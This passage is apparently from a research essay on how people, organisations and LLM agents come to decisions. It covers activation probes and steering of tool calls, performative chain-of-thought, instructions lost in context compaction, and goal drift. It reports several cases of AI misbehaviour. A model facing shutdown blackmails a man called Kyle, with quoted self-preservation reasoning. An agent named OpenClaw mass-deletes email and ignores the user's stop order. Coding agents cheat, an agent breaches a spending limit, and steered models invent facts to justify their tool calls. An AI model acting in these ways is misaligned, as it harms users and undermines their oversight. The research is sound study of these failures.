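In all these experiments, people had no reason to prefer one moment to another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the results extend to choices people care about. Eighteen people were shown pairs of charities and picked one from each pair. In some trials the charity they picked would get $1,000. In others both charities would get $500 whichever they picked. People took about 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1 second over the others. Their picks agreed with their earlier ratings 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% when it didn't.

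The readiness potential appeared clearly before the arbitrary presses but was absent or much weaker before the choices that mattered, even though people saw the same kind of display and made the same movements. The evidence that it was weaker is stronger than the evidence that it was absent, because one of the six analyses was inconclusive about whether it was absent. Either way, researchers can't use the start of this signal to date considered choices in general.

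Considered choices could still have a date despite the missing signal. In the model that Maoz and colleagues propose, these choices also end when activity crosses a threshold, but this electrode doesn't pick up the part of the brain involved, which compares values. Their instructions also encouraged people to have a moment of decision by telling them to press a key as soon as they had decided, whereas someone wondering whether to change careers gets no such instruction.

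Experts under pressure may act for good reasons without weighing options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. Most reported that they hadn't chosen between options. They recognised the kind of fire, knew what to do about it and did it, sometimes after imagining how their plan would work out.

Suppose a commander sees smoke coming through a floor and immediately orders everyone out. A radio recording would date her order to the second, but she may never have been undecided before she gave it. She may be like Mele's woman at her front door, who intends to unlock it without having decided to. But Klein's evidence relies on memory, and a commander could easily forget a quick comparison made during a fire.

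### Decisions that nobody can find

Organisations also do a great deal without anyone choosing it at the time. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, points out that a factory starts production at ten on a Tuesday morning because its founders set it up to produce goods and the staff came to work expecting to produce them, not because someone analysed a problem at nine. Starbuck thinks most of what organisations do happens like this, and that people often come up with the problem afterwards to justify the action.

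Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) argue that researchers often find a decision behind a large and unusual step because they assume there must be one. Their paper, *Opening up Decision Making*, defines a decision as a commitment to action. Researchers usually start from something an organisation did, such as buying a computer, and work back to the moment when it must have committed itself. Langley and colleagues call this *reification*, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They think observers impose the concept of a decision on events, which is often useful but sometimes misleading.

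"Opening Up Decision Making: The View from the Black Stool" begins with a father and daughter who are shopping for his new apartment and can't find anything they like. Then the daughter notices a black stool that would look good against the white counter. Within an hour they have picked out a table, chairs, a rug and cutlery in black, white and grey. When they saw the stool, they may have committed themselves to buying it, to furnishing the apartment or to doing everything in black and white, and it is hard to say which. The shop had run out of the stools, so a researcher who looked for a receipt would not find one.

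A large company's decisions can be just as hard to date. Langley and colleagues quote a General Motors executive who often didn't know when the company had made a decision, because someone would summarise a developing position and the others would nod. They also repeat a story that once circulated in Europe about another large car company, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Perhaps nobody had. One person may have made a clay model, another may have worked out the engineering, and after thousands of smaller choices there was a new car. Langley and colleagues suggest that organisations often converge gradually on an action, without committing themselves at any single point.

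Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, described a similar process in public policy, which she called "decision accretion". She and her colleagues interviewed 155 senior officials in American mental health agencies, many of whom didn't see themselves as making decisions. One official answers an inquiry and another edits a draft regulation. Each step seems minor, but together the steps rule out alternatives until there is a policy that nobody chose as a whole.

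Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, had already asked whether researchers would do better without the concept of a decision. If an organisation can act without first committing itself, researchers who look for the commitment may miss how the action came about. Richard Butler replied that existing theories of decision making could accommodate this doubt, and they do allow for a good deal of disorder. In the "garbage can" theory of 1972, problems, proposals and people come together partly by chance, and participants may perceive a decision even when an action solves none of the problems. Langley and colleagues object that even this theory assumes an identifiable moment of choice. Butler's reply may save the concept of a decision, but anyone who accepts that decisions can be gradual and scattered can't also assume that each has a date.

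Langley and colleagues rely mainly on anecdotes and imagined cases, which can't show how common undatable decisions are. They acknowledge that one research team studied 150 decision processes in 30 British organisations. But they suspect that researchers tend to study bureaucratic organisations and decisions that leave written records, especially purchases of computer equipment. If so, the published studies make decisions look easier to date than they usually are.

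### Making a decision with a signature

When people need someone to answer for an action, they often create a decision that has a date. For example, a board votes and its secretary records the vote in the minutes, or a manager signs a form. This is a little like Mele saying "now!" to himself so that he would have something to report.

Langley and colleagues imagine a company that announces a decision to build a factory. A researcher finds the minute of the board meeting at which the directors approved it. But the company's owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. The minute is good evidence that on a certain day, people with the authority to commit the company did so. The vote may also have changed what others could do. A manager who ordered steel the day before would have exceeded her authority, and a day later she would have been doing her job. The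 directors now have to answer for the factory, even if they only agreed to what the owner wanted. (Courts have separate rules for working out what a company knew.)

The board's minute doesn't show when the matter was settled. The directors may have had no real choice by the time they met, or they may have arrived undecided and split five to four. Much may also have remained undecided after the vote. Starbuck criticises an influential study of a company's decision because it stops at a committee's vote, as if the vote had ended the process. To find out how much a vote settled, an investigator would need to know, for example, whether the company had already bought the land and what would have happened if the board had refused.

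The same is true of a signature on an agent's work. Suppose an approval gate had sent the order for 1,200 air filters to the finance manager, who signed it. The signature would have an exact time, and the manager would be accountable for spending $14,400. But every run resampled from step 11 or later ended in an order over the limit, and step 11 came long before there was anything to sign.

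## When, within one step, is a model's choice settled?

The choice of Northgate might have been settled before the model wrote the first word of its reasoning at step 21 of the filter order, even though that reasoning looks like the process of choosing. Researchers can test this more easily in a language model than in a person because, with a copy of the model, they can record its activations, change them, and rerun the step as often as they like.

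### Predicting a choice and pushing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. For example, researchers might record the activations at the same point in thousands of runs, along with whether the model went on to call a tool. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the model will call a tool. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes, and the researchers then test the probe on new runs. If it predicts those well, the activations contain information about what the model will do, though the model may not use that information.

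*Steering* tests whether changing the activations changes the choice. Researchers average the activations from runs with a tool call (μ₊) and from runs without one (μ₋), and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

They then add this difference to the activations *h* in a new run:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the model away from calling a tool.

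Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two fairly small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their examples came from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which test whether a model calls a tool only when a suitable one is available. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth.

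The probe's predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect again by the end. The probe predicted the same choice before and after the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, either the model changed its choice or the early prediction was wrong. Early predictions matched the final ones less often in a third model, GPT-OSS-20B.

For the steering tests, Esakkiraja and colleagues used 100 new examples in each direction for each model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering changed the model's choice in these shares of cases:

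| Model and benchmark | Stopped a tool call | Induced a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed 0% of the choices, so the effect depended on which direction they used.

The models often wrote reasoning that justified the choice the researchers had steered them toward. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play songs, but with steering, it reasoned that setting the volume must be the right response and set it to 100. When another user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton and the researchers steered the model away from its search tool, it wrote nearly three times as much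 reasoning, questioned whether it needed to know the state, and asked the user for more details.

Two other language models sorted these responses into categories. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of those, both found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell that steering had caused the call.

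### Why a predictable choice may still be open

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate in text. High probe scores don't establish this, because the prompt alone may determine the choice. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, anyone who reads the request can predict that a sensible model won't call the tool, even though they haven't found the model's decision. A probe could likewise succeed by detecting features of the request that will later lead the model to its choice.

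A fairer test compares the probe with a prediction made from the prompt alone. Mendi and Bent (2026) did this in *Why2Speak*, with an assistant that follows a group conversation and has to speak or stay silent. When the model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned before choosing, a probe on its activations scored 0.664 before the reasoning and 0.976 after it, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. A classifier that had only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, which is within the margin of error of the probe's score before the reasoning. So before the model reasoned, there was little sign of a choice beyond what could be predicted from the conversation.

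Mendi and Bent also trained the same model to choose directly, without reasoning. A probe at the same point in the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text. This model had apparently settled its choice by the time it finished reading. Training and the option to reason can therefore change when a model settles a choice, so its design doesn't fix the timing. The score of 0.976 should be read with some caution, though, because a probe at the end of the reasoning may simply pick up what the model has just written.

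Another comparison suggests that the answer can fall in between. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicted how a 70-billion-parameter model would respond, with an accuracy of 0.866. A similar probe, trained on a one-billion-parameter model that had read the same prompts but written none of the responses, reached 0.72. Many of the responses could therefore be predicted from the prompts alone, and part of the difference between the two probes may come from the larger model's more detailed reading of the prompts.

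How much a model settles in advance also depends on how much it needs to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes on five small models predicted the answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly before the models began reasoning. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' answers most, the probes scored from 0.69 to 0.88, probably because the models worked out those answers as they wrote.

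A model's early leaning might also change before it answers. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Nearly all its answers were "walk", which would leave the car at home. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine six runs that ended in "drive". Given the activations from just before the answer, the second model still reported "walk" in five of the six. Qwen3-8B may have switched to "drive" late, or the second model may instead have been wrong, since it was right in only three of the six runs even when its input included the activations for the answer itself.

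Steering changes what the model does, but this doesn't show that the choice was settled before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned, so it may have changed the choice then. Their results are consistent with this. When Qwen3-4B answered When2Call questions without reasoning, steering induced a tool call in 29% of cases, compared with 62% when it reasoned. Reasoning gives the vector more text over which to act. A better test would add the vector only before the first word of reasoning.

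### One verb and one layer

The timing is easier to study in a model that doesn't reason before it acts. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so that its first token was either a marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. They wrote pairs of long prompts that differed in a single verb. For example, the model called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a piece of code, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice, and set aside 200 for testing.

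A language model computes each token in a series of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B), each of which adds its results to a running total that later layers use. To find where the difference between the verbs mattered, Gong and colleagues copied activations from the "write" run into the matching "discuss" run, a method called *patching*. In the early layers, the verb's effect was concentrated at the verb itself. By layer 24, it had moved to the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts its first token. Copying the activations there restored the tool call in all 200 test pairs. Adding the average difference in activations between the two kinds of run worked just as well, and subtracting it from the "write" runs stopped every call.

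These results also show that a probe can predict a choice many layers before the model makes it. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request from layer 1, and because the verb determines the choice in these pairs, it could also predict the choice from that layer. The state that controls the call formed mostly in layers 20 to 23.

Even this choice isn't settled at an exact point within the computation of a single token. The researchers repeated the steering test at neighbouring layers, with a separate direction for each. At layer 22, adding the direction produced a call in 82% of the "discuss" cases, while subtracting it left 46% of the calls in place. The figures were 100% and 12% at layer 23, and 100% and 0% at layer 24.

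Whether the model calls a tool also depends on the scaffold, which included a template showing the format of a tool call. With only this part of the scaffold present, the model was almost certain to call a tool, even when asked to "discuss" the code. Without the template, it almost never did. With the full scaffold, the probability of a call was about 0.85 for a neutral verb such as "handle" and less than 0.01 for verbs such as "discuss". So the template makes the model ready to call tools, and some requests suppress this. The choice also depends on which tools are available. When asked to "review", the model made a call in 4% of cases when the tool wrote files and in every case when the tool submitted reviews.

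Gong and colleagues then tried the same direction in the middle of simulated customer-service runs, where the context was between about 5,000 and 16,000 tokens long and the agent had at least 16 tools. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the direction stopped 36.7% of the calls the agent would otherwise have made, and adding it induced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the agent would have replied in text. A random push of the same size stopped 1.5% of calls and induced none. In six other models, subtraction stopped between 61% and 97% of calls, while addition induced calls on between 8% and 92% of text turns. The direction still matters in long runs, but Qwen3-8B made most of its calls even after it was subtracted, so something else supported them.

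One direction can control a choice even though many parts of the model contribute to it. Gong and colleagues found 18 components whose activations were enough to reproduce the model's preference for a call, but random sets of the same size did nearly as well. When they ranked connections by importance, they had to keep 100,000 of them, among more than 1,000 components, to recover about 81% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

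Both findings can be true because many components add to the running total before layer 24, and later components respond to the result. Researchers can tip the choice either way by adding one large contribution at that point, but without it the choice depends on all the smaller ones. The experiment found a place where these contributions come together, but it didn't find a part of the model that decides on its own.

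### Settling while the model reasons

When a model reasons in text, each sentence it writes becomes part of its input, so its preference can change before it finishes. Researchers can track these changes by stopping the reasoning at many points and forcing the model to answer immediately.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B in a simple game where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned through 1,276 choices of where to go. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and the median choice settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 cases the researchers could identify a sentence that committed the model to a move. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

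Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a more sudden change in the same model when it answered questions in mathematics, logic and science. On one set of mathematics problems, the sentence that most increased its confidence typically did so by 4.6 times as much as the next most important sentence. They call this point the "commitment boundary". In GPT-OSS-20B it came on average 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the questions, and in one of Google's Gemma models 13% to 23%. The models often rechecked their answers afterwards, but this had little effect.

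The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a mathematics problem can depend on one calculation, while a move in a game has to be compared with other moves. How the cases were selected probably matters too. Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning clearly helped, dropping those in which the model's confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. This makes large jumps more likely among the remaining runs.

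A forced answer also doesn't necessarily show that the model has made its choice. A juror who has to vote on the first morning of a trial will name a verdict even if she hasn't reached one. Okcu and colleagues date the model's commitment to the earliest point after which its forced answer never changes. Every completed piece of reasoning has such a point, and nobody can identify it until the reasoning is over.

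Even when a model's preference has settled, in the sense that the model would keep it if left alone, one sentence can often overturn it. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, then forced an answer. The sentence always switched the answer when the model had given less than 70% probability to the move it eventually made. It still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only about 10% of cases.

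Editing the activations worked much less well. At a site where a probe could measure how decided the model was, adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Other edits might work better, but being able to measure the state of a choice at a site doesn't necessarily mean the choice can easily be changed there.

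### Does the written reasoning show when the model chose?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared a probe on the activations with a second language model that read only the reasoning and reported when it pointed to a final answer. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. Forcing the models to answer early gave similar results, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone because the models themselves produced the answers. On difficult science questions, the probe and the second model improved together for DeepSeek-R1, but a clear gap between them remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

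In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to the easier questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. One of these questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the answer didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle on an answer earlier on the same questions. If this continues, better models may effectively choose an answer before they write their reasoning, even on tasks that now require real reasoning.

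But much of the written reasoning does reflect a choice in progress. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation were about twice as common in other responses as in the consistently confident ones. In a question about Python, the model's reasoning first favoured an answer that was right for an older version, then corrected it, and the probe's prediction switched at about the same time. But across many responses, such sentences didn't reliably occur close to changes in the probe's prediction. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's choice changed.

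We can also know when a model chose without knowing which of its stated reasons mattered. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this using a well-known test scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. They collected 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all leading to blackmail, and resampled 100 times from each sentence to see how the outcomes changed without it.

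One difficulty is that a model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They measured its effect by how far the probabilities of the different outcomes, from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown, then differed from those with the sentence in place:

effect = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(outcome without the idea) ‖ *p*(outcome with the sentence)]

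Here *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to get rid of. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had more effect.

An investigator who took the reasoning at face value would probably quote the sentence about survival as the motive, although removing that sentence would have changed almost nothing. The threat of being shut down could still have affected the plan, because it would have remained in the prompt.

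In some cases no single sentence settles the choice. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. As they copied longer parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the professor's answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small steps, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it backtracked.

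Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, but sentences the model could plausibly have written at that point sometimes prevented blackmail altogether. This seems to conflict with the game experiment, where one inserted sentence often switched the move. The results may differ because Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate answer, while the models in the blackmail scenario went on reasoning and could ignore or overrule the new sentence.

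The sentence at step 21 that names Northgate and 1,200 filters is therefore useful but limited evidence about the filter order. The model had probably settled on the order by the time it wrote that sentence, but it may have done so a few sentences earlier or before it began to reason. The reasons it gave may also not be the ones that led to the choice.

### The next action and the rest of the run

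These experiments all concern a single answer or the next action. Even in the customer-service runs, Gong and colleagues looked only at the first token after each push. An agent that skips a tool call at one step may make it at the next, just as the models in the blackmail scenario could return to an idea after the researchers removed it. The 36.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how many calls the agent would have avoided over a whole run.

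Suppose engineers probed the purchasing agent at step 21, made the right comparisons with the prompt, and found that it had settled on Northgate before it began to reason. They would know when in that step it chose the supplier. They still wouldn't know why the order broke the spending limit, because earlier steps had already made the breach almost certain.

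## How do retrievals, summaries and plan changes shape a later action?

The purchasing agent broke the spending limit at step 22, but the old supplier list from step 3, the incomplete summary at step 9 and the plan at step 10 to buy in bulk had made this likely. The agent didn't choose a supplier or place an order at any of those earlier steps, but each one changed the text that the model read afterwards. An early step can affect a later one only by changing that text or something outside the agent, such as a file or a share portfolio.

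### A file read at turn 3

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use a form of resampling to train coding agents. They return to some step of a run and make the model take a different action there. A run scores 1 if the finished code passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails. The credit for the step is the difference between the two scores:

credit = score of the original run − score of the run with the other action

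In one example, an agent had to fix a numerical-precision bug in a scientific library. It read a test file at turn 3 and noticed how much error the tests tolerated. It changed one line of code at turn 7, submitted its work at turn 11 and passed. In the rerun, the agent opened the documentation at turn 3 instead, never found the right tolerance, and failed. Turn 3 therefore received a credit of 1, although the agent had changed no code there.

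Li and colleagues warn that a single pair of continuations doesn't establish what one action caused. Every later step involves chance, so the second run might have failed for some other reason. To measure the effect of reading the file, an engineer would have to continue many times from each version of turn 3 and compare the success rates. The example also doesn't show that the edit at turn 7 was unimportant, since a wrong edit there would also have failed. In another of their examples, the difference arose at the edit itself, at turn 12. The agent passed when it made a correct change and failed when it rewrote more of the code.

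Over many such comparisons, the credits seem to contain useful information. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with them solved 41.7% of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 36.7% for a model trained for the same time on the overall result alone. The improvement doesn't show how often reading matters, because the method favours edits over reads when it selects steps to rerun.

*Stored memories* can have an even larger effect. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), agents with an external record of their commitments played an interactive puzzle game for 200 to 400 actions. They abandoned their plans at a rate of 0, compared with 1 without the record, while a separate measure of error stayed at zero. But this result comes from one game and only two usable runs without the record. Abandonment was also measured against the plan the agent would have followed if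 it had kept the record, which makes a high rate less surprising.

### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails in bulk and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

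This explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and other things may have contributed. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it the new inbox, so its context may have been full of examples of the behaviour she wanted to prevent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed some. To check her explanation, someone would need the text the agent was reading when it started deleting emails.

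A controlled version of the incident supports her. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar instruction in 100 sessions and compacted its context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email afterwards in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%).

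When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summaries were the same, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one session the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional and spam email, so an agent reading it would have a different task as well as a missing instruction.

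How often summaries lose instructions depends heavily on the setting. In a wider test by Wang and colleagues, only 17% of instructions survived on average, but the researchers had assembled many of the contexts from unrelated conversations, where a single early instruction is easy to miss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next summary. The summaries dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions about how to work and a similar share of those about what to leave alone.

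Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries lose restrictions because a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. The spending rule in the filter order is one such restriction. Losses also build up over a run, because each summary is based on the one before. In programming tasks with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the scaffold included an instruction to keep such constraints. Models differed greatly, with summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 missing an average of 0.5 rules and those by GPT-5.3-Codex missing 2.7.

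A lost rule doesn't always explain a later breach, however. In these tasks, cheating began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't have caused it. Salle and colleagues suggest instead that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

### Drifting from a goal

An agent can also move away from its goal while the original instruction is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. An agent might have the goal of maximising profit, while news stories and emails pressed it to reduce carbon emissions instead. Each run lasted 30 trading quarters. The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal with the share it invested that way when there was no pressure:

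drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

Negative results count as zero, so scores run from 0 to 1. When a plain instruction set profit as the goal, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to reduce emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced drift in both cases.

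Agents had more trouble when they had to change plans partway through. In this version of the task, they had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters, which took more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones, so their earlier purchases continued to affect the result.

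To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. In most cases, the agents then drifted much less. Next, the researchers restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies and tool calls with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these turns. Distance from the original instruction therefore seemed to matter less than the agent's tendency to repeat patterns in its context. The researchers call the second test only suggestive, because most of the correlations used to interpret it weren't statistically significant.

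Newer models hardly drifted in the 30-quarter test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next 10 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. The models had all taken over the same run, so its history alone didn't determine what they did next. The researchers ran each model only ten times, and most models' results varied considerably between runs.

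More recent evidence from long tasks is more reassuring about goals than about rules. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over about a thousand model calls, with several compactions, and scored between 96% and 100% for staying on the goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and much of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. When agents went wrong, they tended to break rules about how to work, which fits the pattern Salle and colleagues found in summaries.

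Some long runs still collapse for reasons that are harder to trace. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), every model tested on running a simulated vending-machine business had some runs that fell apart and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly connected to how full the context was.

### Going back and choosing again

An early plan doesn't have to determine the rest of a run. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned far ahead, guessing at what they couldn't yet see, with agents that planned only around what they had observed. Both kinds were about equally accurate overall. The long plans failed more often, and the agents replaced them efficiently only when their guesses were based on good information.

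Agents can also return to the point where they went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and surroundings before every action. A language model reviews the run from time to time, or when the agent asks for help. If it judges that the run is failing, it selects the latest saved point that would remove the obstacle if restored. The system then restores the context and surroundings, and the agent continues with notes on what it learned from the failed attempt.

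On a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in the following shares of tasks:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 67.9% |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% |

The full method used about one rollback per task, so agents could often undo a bad commitment without starting again. But rollback alone added only 1.5 percentage points. An agent that returns to an earlier context without learning anything may well repeat the mistake.

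In the filter order, a rollback from step 21 to step 10 would help much more if the agent carried back a note about the spending limit, because the summary at step 9 had already removed the limit. After step 22, a rollback could restore the agent's context, but Northgate would still have the order. Yu and colleagues worked mostly in simulated worlds, which are easy to restore.

### Is a misleading briefing part of the choice?

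These experiments show that early steps can change later actions, but an early cause of a decision isn't necessarily part of it. Suppose a minister closes a hospital because a briefing overstated its costs. She would have kept it open if the briefing had been accurate, but she made her choice after reading it, and the briefing is not part of that choice. Someone could similarly argue that the purchasing agent decided at step 21, and that the old price list and the missing rule affected its decision without being part of it.

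Rerunning the agent from an earlier step can't refute this argument, because changing that step can change the outcome whether the step was a cause of the decision or part of it. Better evidence would show whether the agent was already responding at that step to the question it settled with its later action. If the minister had told her officials to leave out anything in the hospital's favour, she had begun to decide before the briefing reached her, whereas an official's accidental error about the hospital's costs would only have influenced her.

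An engineer could test the summary at step 9 by preparing two copies of the context, identical except that one sets the spending limit at $10,000 and the other at $100,000, and having the model summarise each copy many times. Only the lower limit would rule out some of the bulk discounts in the catalogues. If the rule disappeared equally often from both sets of summaries, its loss would look like an accident that influenced the purchase. If the lower limit disappeared more often, the model would seem to favour a large order already when it wrote the summary. This would be striking, because a careful summariser should be more likely to keep a rule that matters. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating agents stop restating the rules, which would lead to a similar pattern, but they didn't test this.

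For a retrieval, the engineer could supply the same document herself. In the coding example, she could paste the test file into the failed run just after turn 3. If the agent then succeeded as often as when it had opened the file itself, the reading mattered only for the information it provided, as a briefing does. Some influences on agents seem even less like decisions. The random strings in Arike and colleagues' experiment contained nothing about profit or emissions, yet they made drift worse.

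The plan at step 10 is the strongest candidate for being part of the decision, because the agent wrote it in answer to the question of how to restock, and the later order carried it out. But the model reads its own plan as text, just as it reads a user's suggestion. To test whether the plan's source matters, the engineer could tempt the agent with a better offer, as in the test of Bratman's theory, but label the plan as a colleague's idea in half the runs. If the agent gave up the plan only when it had the colleague's label, the plan would be working as a commitment. If the label made no difference, the plan might be just another piece of advice. The models that continued GPT-4o mini's drift give some reason to expect that the label would make no difference, since they carried on with a course they hadn't chosen.

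## Can one step of a failed run be named as the decisive one?

When a run fails, engineers usually want to know which step to fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists rewriting a prompt, repairing a tool, retraining a model and revising an incident report as possible responses to the answer. In the filter order, an engineer who blamed the summary at step 9 would change how the scaffold summarises, while one who blamed the search at step 3 would replace the old supplier list.

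Since 2025 researchers have been building tools to find the decisive step, and most of these tools name exactly one step per failure. They are often wrong. Each failure may have a decisive step that the tools miss. Or several steps may be equally decisive, or none may be, and in those cases a better search for a single step wouldn't help.

### One label per failure

The standard test for these tools is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators labelled each log with the responsible agent and one decisive error. Zhang and colleagues accept that a run may contain several errors whose correction would have saved it, and in that case they count the earliest as decisive. Later researchers have kept this rule, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*,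 describe the target step as "unique by definition". That is accurate, but the step is unique because the rule selects the earliest error, so its uniqueness isn't evidence that each failure has one cause.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the labelled agents and steps. The best method for finding agents was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best for finding steps, and it was right in 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step about as often. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the accuracy of random guessing at 19.1% on the 126 logs that are mostly short and 4.2% on the 58 that are mostly long, or about 14% across all 184 logs.

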